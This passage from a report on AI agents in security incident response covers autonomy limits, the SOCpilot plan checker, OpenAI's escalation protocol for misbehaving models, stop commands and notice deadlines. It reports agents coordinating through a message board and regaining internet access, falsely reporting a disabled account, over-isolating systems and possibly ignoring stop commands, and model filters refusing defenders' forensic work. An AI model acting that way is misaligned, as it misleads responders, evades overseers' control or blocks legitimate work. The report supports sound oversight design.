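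An agent may raise an incident's severity on its own, because a needless page does little harm, but it should only propose lowering it. A lower severity can keep people from looking at a real attack, as it did at Hugging Face. Closing an incident carries the same risk, and in the Microsoft trial, people often accepted an agent's wrong assurance that something was harmless.

Every decision also needs a deputy who is allowed to make it. If the commander is on a flight and nobody else may disable accounts, nobody can approve the agent's proposal to disable one, and the intruder stays active.

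### The case for more autonomy, and for less

Attack speed is the main argument for letting agents do more. SANS estimates that AI attackers gain higher privileges and move between machines about 47 times as fast as human attackers. At that rate, a step that takes a person an hour takes about 77 seconds, which is less time than the engineer needs to phone the administrator. Staff shortages add to the problem. The Vectra AI survey suggests that many alerts get no attention, so nobody would decide how to handle those if an agent didn't.

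The speed estimate covers only part of an attack, though. The attack on Hugging Face took about four days from the first probes to its full extent, and the first three were quiet reconnaissance. Someone who had seen the early alerts would have had plenty of time to approve a response.

Abuadbba, Hicks and colleagues (2025) warn in *From Promise to Peril* that invented facts in an incident report could mislead the people who plan the recovery or notify customers. A model that loses track of a long incident may also repeat a step already taken, and encrypting the same data twice could make it permanently inaccessible. They argue from the weaknesses of older models and do not measure how often these errors happen. Barnes's OpenSec simulation is stronger evidence for caution, because all four models in it isolated or blocked things that had no part in the attack.

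Speed is a good reason to let an agent isolate a laptop, because doing so can stop an intruder from spreading to other machines. Publishing a statement or closing an incident doesn't slow the intruder down, so those decisions shouldn't be given to an agent just to save time. Disabling many accounts is the hardest case. A company that expects very fast attacks could approve it in advance within narrow limits, such as up to ten accounts that have all signed in from the same compromised laptop.

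### Checking a plan with a program

A company can enforce part of this table with ordinary software. *SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Vaz de Meneses and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that checks a model's response plan before an analyst reads it. The model cannot carry out anything itself. It chooses from five actions: collect forensic evidence, isolate a machine, reset administrator credentials, block an outside address, and restore a machine to service.

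The program applies four rules:

| Rule | What the program does if a plan breaks it |
|---|---|
| Isolate the machine if telemetry shows a reverse shell, a connection through which an intruder can run commands | Adds the isolation |
| Collect evidence before restoring a machine | Adds the evidence collection first |
| Get approval before restoring a machine | Removes the restoration |
| Get approval before isolating a machine | Removes the isolation |

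Checking a plan works as follows:

1. The model reads the incident data and returns a list of actions.
2. The program discards any action that is not in the catalogue.
3. It adds any required action that is missing.
4. It adds any step that has to come before another one.
5. It looks for approval in the incident record and removes actions that need approval but have none. In another mode, it keeps them for a person to decide.
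6. It records every change and the rule behind it.

Suppose a plan contains only "restore the machine". The program adds evidence collection, because restoring a machine can destroy traces of the attack. It then removes the restoration step because it finds no approval for it. The analyst receives a plan to collect evidence, along with a record of both changes.

Barbieri and colleagues tested this on 200 closed incidents from a financial company's security centre. Two models each wrote two plans for each incident, one with the rules in their instructions and one without, for a total of 800.

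| Model | Plans that broke a rule, without the rules in the instructions | Plans that broke a rule, with them |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 47% |

The researchers do not know why the rules made Claude's plans worse. Three repeats of the test gave almost the same results, so chance probably doesn't explain the difference. A team that adds its policy to an agent's instructions should therefore measure the effect on the agent's plans, and do so again whenever the team changes models.

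The program changed 56% of the plans. Of the 466 actions it removed, 431 were restorations and 35 were isolations. No plan lost a step that the company's analysts had taken in the same incident, but this seems to result from the test's design. The analysts' records contained no restorations, so removing one could not count as a loss. The approvals for isolation came from the analysts' recorded tasks, not from a separate approval log, so any isolation an analyst had carried out was treated as approved. For the same reason, the analysts' own rate of zero violations is weak evidence of how carefully they follow policy.

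The word "violation" also makes the models look more dangerous than they were. They were writing proposals for an analyst, who could have read "restore the machine" as a request for approval. In practice, it is probably better to let a person decide on such actions, although this gives the analyst more to read.

None of the 800 plans triggered the rules about required steps and order, but those rules could conflict with the approval rules. For example, after a reverse shell, the program would add a step to isolate the machine and might then remove it because it lacked approval. A company that wants its agents to isolate machines quickly has to settle such conflicts in advance.

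Such a program can enforce only the rules people have written. Analysts reset administrator credentials in 191 of the 200 incidents, but the models left this step out of about two-thirds of their plans for those incidents. The program did not flag the omission because no rule required the step. In the payments example, the program could have held back the server shutdown, but it could not have found the second laptop.

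### OpenAI's planned escalation protocol

OpenAI is writing a protocol for incidents in which its own models misbehave. It adds the protocol to an existing safety response plan and divides it into four parts:

| Part | What it is meant to settle |
|---|---|
| Severity triggers | Which behaviour staff must escalate, and the response at each level. Examples are attempts to get around a security boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and getting around another company's security controls |
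| Escalation | How staff assess and pass on a warning from a monitor or an employee |
| Teams | Which security, safety and other teams must take part |
| Decision rights | Who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems, order containment, coordinate notices to affected parties, and approve a return to service |

The new protocol makes coordination between agents a trigger for escalation, to address the mistake of 27 June, when on-call staff let the run continue. The message board alone should now be enough to require escalation, even if nobody has yet seen any damage.

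It also matters that someone has separate authority to approve a return to service. In July, agents reached the internet again one day after OpenAI resumed its evaluations with the rebuilt server. Someone explicitly responsible for approving the restart would have had a reason to ask what the agents had been doing on the old server.

OpenAI has not said which person or role will hold each right. Responders who receive a page are already allowed to end the experiments concerned, and the 30-minute rule sets out when to pause. OpenAI is also building a tool to stop evaluations company-wide by workload, type of agent or task. Such a tool would have helped in July, when the agents behind the intrusion came from several runs.

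### One record and one owner for each action

When several agents and people respond together, they need one current incident record. In the payments example, the chat channel, the ticket and the handover report could each give a different number of affected laptops. If the commander makes one of them the official record, everyone knows which to correct and which to trust when they differ. The record should be somewhere the intruder cannot read, and each statement in it needs a source and the time it was last checked.

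With a shared record, OpenAI's leaders might have learned in July what another team had seen in May, but only if that team had considered the message board worth reporting. This is one reason to define triggers as well.

Each action also needs exactly one owner. If two agents reset the administrator password, the second reset can lock out the engineer who is using the first new password. If each agent assumes the other is doing it, nobody resets the password. An agent can own an action, but a named person should be responsible for that agent, because somebody has to notice if the agent fails.

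The owner of a task has to acknowledge it, because a delivered message may be unread. A reply of "OK" could refer to any of the last three requests, so a better reply repeats the task and gives the time of the next report, such as "I am isolating the second laptop and will report by 03:05." If no reply arrives within five minutes, the commander reassigns the task and records the new owner. The first owner may read the request late, so they should check the record before starting.

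### A stop command that works mid-task

An agent may be on the fourth of ten steps when the commander learns that the plan is wrong. Typing "stop" in the chat is unreliable, because the agent may not read the channel until it finishes, or may not obey. The software that runs the agent's tools should check for a stop command before every action and block further actions once it finds one. OpenAI's Control Room uses a similar design.

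A stop command also has to reach any other agents doing part of the work and any queued jobs. Otherwise an agent could stop at 02:50, and a command it scheduled earlier could still disable 300 accounts at 03:00.

Stopping a task partway can also be dangerous. Suppose the agent has changed a database password on one payment server but not on the other, and half of all payments now fail. The software should list which steps the agent finished, which it left partly done and which it never began, so that the commander can decide whether to complete the change or reverse it.

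Any authenticated responder should be able to stop an agent, since a short pause usually does little harm, but only the commander should restart it. An intruder with a responder's account could also stop agents to halt the defence, so every stop should page the commander.

### Withdrawing a wrong update

In the payments example, the agent wrongly reported at 02:40 that it had disabled the administrator account. Twenty minutes later, that claim could be in the incident record, the handover report, a message to executives, another agent's memory and a draft notice to a regulator. Correcting the chat message doesn't correct these copies, and the next shift may read only the handover report.

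Software can give each statement an identifier and keep it attached when an agent or person reuses the statement. When a statement needs correcting, the owner of the record can search for its identifier to find the copies. The search will miss paraphrases by people, so the correction also has to go to everyone who received the original.

A useful correction says what was wrong and what readers should do about it:

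> Correction at 03:00: the administrator account was still active until 02:55. The 02:40 update incorrectly listed it as disabled. Anyone who stopped watching the account because of that update should check its activity from 02:40 to 02:55.

When a message is corrected, the original should stay visible, clearly marked as withdrawn. If someone deletes it, people who acted on it may not connect the correction with what they read, and investigators lose evidence of who knew what.

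The software should replace a false statement in an agent's memory, not just send a correction, because an agent that has both may use either one. It should also pause any task that depends on the false statement. If an agent had started restoring the payment servers because its memory listed the account as disabled, correcting that entry would not undo the restoration.

Teams can write a template for withdrawal notices in advance. Hawaii's emergency agency had no template when it needed to withdraw its false missile alert.

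### Notices to regulators and investors

Laws set deadlines for some external notices, often before responders have established the facts. The EU's NIS2 directive, which EUR-Lex's *NIS 2 Directive* (2022) lists as in force, covers organisations in important sectors such as energy, transport and digital services. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies when a breach affects personal data. In the United States, publicly traded companies report material incidents (those that matter to investors) to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on Form 8-K.

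| Notice | The clock starts when the company | Deadline | What can wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 early warning | Becomes aware of a significant incident | 24 hours | The assessment of severity and impact |
| NIS2 incident notification | Becomes aware of the incident | 72 hours | A full account, and technical signs of the intrusion that are not yet available |
| NIS2 final report | Submits the incident notification | One month | The final report itself, if the incident continues; the company sends a progress report instead |
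| GDPR notice to the data protection authority | Becomes aware of a personal data breach | 72 hours | Details it does not yet have, which it can send in stages |
| SEC Form 8-K | Decides that the incident is material | Four business days | Required details that it has not determined, such as the impact |

The NIS2 early warning requires very little information. According to Springlex (2022), it indicates, where applicable, whether the company *suspects* a malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries. The 72-hour notification adds an initial assessment of severity and impact. According to the law firm Hannes Snellman, if the incident is still going on when the final report is due, the deadline moves to one month after the company finishes handling it. Companies that provide trust services, such as electronic signatures, must submit the notification itself within 24 hours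 when an incident affects those services.

The SEC's filing period starts later because the company first has to decide, without unreasonable delay, whether the incident is material. Gerding (2024), in *Disclosure of Cybersecurity Incidents Determined To Be Material and Other Cybersecurity Incidents*, explains that a company can consider an incident serious enough to be material before knowing its impact. The first filing then has to describe the nature, scope and timing of the incident and state that the impact is undetermined. The company must file an amendment within four business days of learning the missing information.

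Suppose all three sets of rules apply to the company in the payments example, and the engineer confirms the intrusion at 02:45 on Saturday. The NIS2 early warning is due by 02:45 on Sunday and the notification by 02:45 on Tuesday. If investigators discover on Sunday afternoon that the intruder opened customers' records, the GDPR notice may not be due until Wednesday afternoon. If the directors decide on Monday that the incident is material, the Form 8-K is due on Friday. The company's lawyers should decide whether the clock started with the agent's message at 02:10 or with the engineer's confirmation, so the incident record should show both times.

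An agent can track these deadlines and draft the notices from the record. A first draft could read:

> The company suspects that an intruder used an administrator account from 02:05 on Saturday. It has disabled the account and isolated two laptops. The intruder could have reached customers' payment data, but the company has not determined whether this happened or how the intruder got in.

A model might easily add that there is "no evidence" of stolen data. At 02:45 on Saturday, this would be true only because nobody had looked. A lawyer unaware of this could send a misleading assurance to a regulator.

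Real notices leave facts open in the same way. When Hugging Face announced its intrusion on 16 July, it said the intruder had reached some internal datasets and credentials, and that the company was still assessing whether this affected any partner or customer data. According to the law firm Debevoise (2025), the clothing company V.F. Corporation amended its Form 8-K in January 2024 to add detail about the scope, nature and impact of an incident. The amendment reported no additional material impact.

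Companies complain that the deadlines interfere with the response. DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026) argues that inconsistent timelines force companies to file premature updates. The association, which represents technology companies, wants a single entry point for reports under six EU laws. NIS2's preamble says that reporting should not take resources away from handling the incident (*NIS 2 Directive Preamble 101 to 110*). The 24-hour warning seems brief enough to meet that aim, and the authority should reply within a day where possible. Sending several notices with different contents is a greater burden and leaves more copies to correct when a fact turns out to be wrong.

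EU bodies agreed common templates for NIS2 and GDPR reports in May and June 2026, but companies still have to use several national portals, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that in October the EU's member states agreed a negotiating position that would extend the GDPR deadline from 72 to 96 hours and require a notice only when a breach is likely to cause a high risk to people. Talks with the European Parliament start only after its members agree their own position, so the 72-hour deadline still applies.

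The American rules may change too. In April, five financial trade associations urged the SEC to rescind or narrow its incident disclosure rule, according to Gharia's *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter* (2026). A separate rule would give operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report a substantial incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. It was still under White House review in November and is not yet in force, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026).

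### When the response tools fail

A response plan that depends on an AI agent also has to cover what happens if the agent fails. When Hugging Face's staff began to analyse the July intrusion, they sent the attacker's commands and code to leading commercial models. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the filters could not distinguish defenders from attackers.

The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on the company's own machines. Agents built on it went through more than 17,000 recorded events, reconstructed the timeline and identified the stolen credentials. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the attack data, which contained working credentials, inside the company.

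Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and vet a fallback model before an incident. According to SANS, the company's own team acknowledged that it had not checked its fallback model for hidden behaviour, such as a tendency to ignore certain attacks.

Few companies have the hardware to run a large model. SANS recommends that small teams arrange access through an outside provider in advance, with software that can switch between models. This is cheaper than running a large model in-house, but attack data and any credentials in it would leave the company. The provider could also still refuse the material or have an outage. A team should test the arrangement with realistic attack data, because a provider that accepts ordinary questions may block evidence from a real intrusion.

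Switching models can also change how well an agent follows the rules. In the SOCpilot test, the same policy text had opposite effects on the two models. The agent's credentials and the program that checks its plans should therefore limit its authority, since those limits still apply after a switch. A fallback model that only analyses logs needs no permission to change anything.

Some tasks should not depend on any model. At least one person on every shift should know how to isolate a machine and disable an account by hand, and should have a printed list of phone numbers for reaching the commander.

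### Exercises and what to measure

A team can test these arrangements by causing small failures on purpose. An exercise controller introduces each failure and records what happens.

| Failure | What the controller does | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| False message | Posts a false request for a mass account shutdown from the response agent's real account | Time until someone checks the approval record; number of accounts that responders would have disabled; share of copies they later correct |
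| Missed page | Blocks the first page to the on-call engineer at 2 a.m. on a Saturday | Time until a deputy acknowledges the incident |
| Lost channel | Closes the main chat system in the middle of the response | Time until every named role has joined the out-of-band channel; number of tasks with no owner or two owners; whether anyone joins without an identity check |
| Refusing model | Blocks the usual model from reading the evidence | Time until the fallback model produces a timeline that analysts accept |
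| Wrong plan | Tells the commander that a running plan is wrong | Time from the stop command to the agent's last action; number of half-finished steps that the record omits |

SANS suggests similar tests, including whether a slow attack that begins at 2 a.m. on a Saturday would trigger a page within an hour. It asks how long a company would take to replace every credential, and when it last did so in practice. It also asks whether the team has rehearsed two serious incidents in the same week, which would show whether one commander and one set of deputies are enough.

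The exercise controller should mix urgent true messages with the false ones and measure how long the team takes to act on the true ones. If every message were false, a team could get a perfect score by rejecting them all. If a new check stops every false request but increases the time to isolate a compromised laptop from two minutes to twenty, the team can use the earlier cost formulas to decide whether to keep the check.

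The exercise must not cause a real incident the way Hawaii's missile drill did. The controller should use test accounts, block any message from leaving the exercise group, and agree on a phrase that ends the exercise immediately if a real attack begins.

A few successful exercises are weak evidence of reliability. A team that passes ten in a row could still have a true failure rate as high as 26%, because a team with that rate has about a 5% chance of passing all ten. Large exercises are too expensive to repeat often, but test pages are easy to send. A team that sends one at a random hour every week and misses none in a year can be fairly confident that it would miss fewer than 6% of pages in similar conditions.
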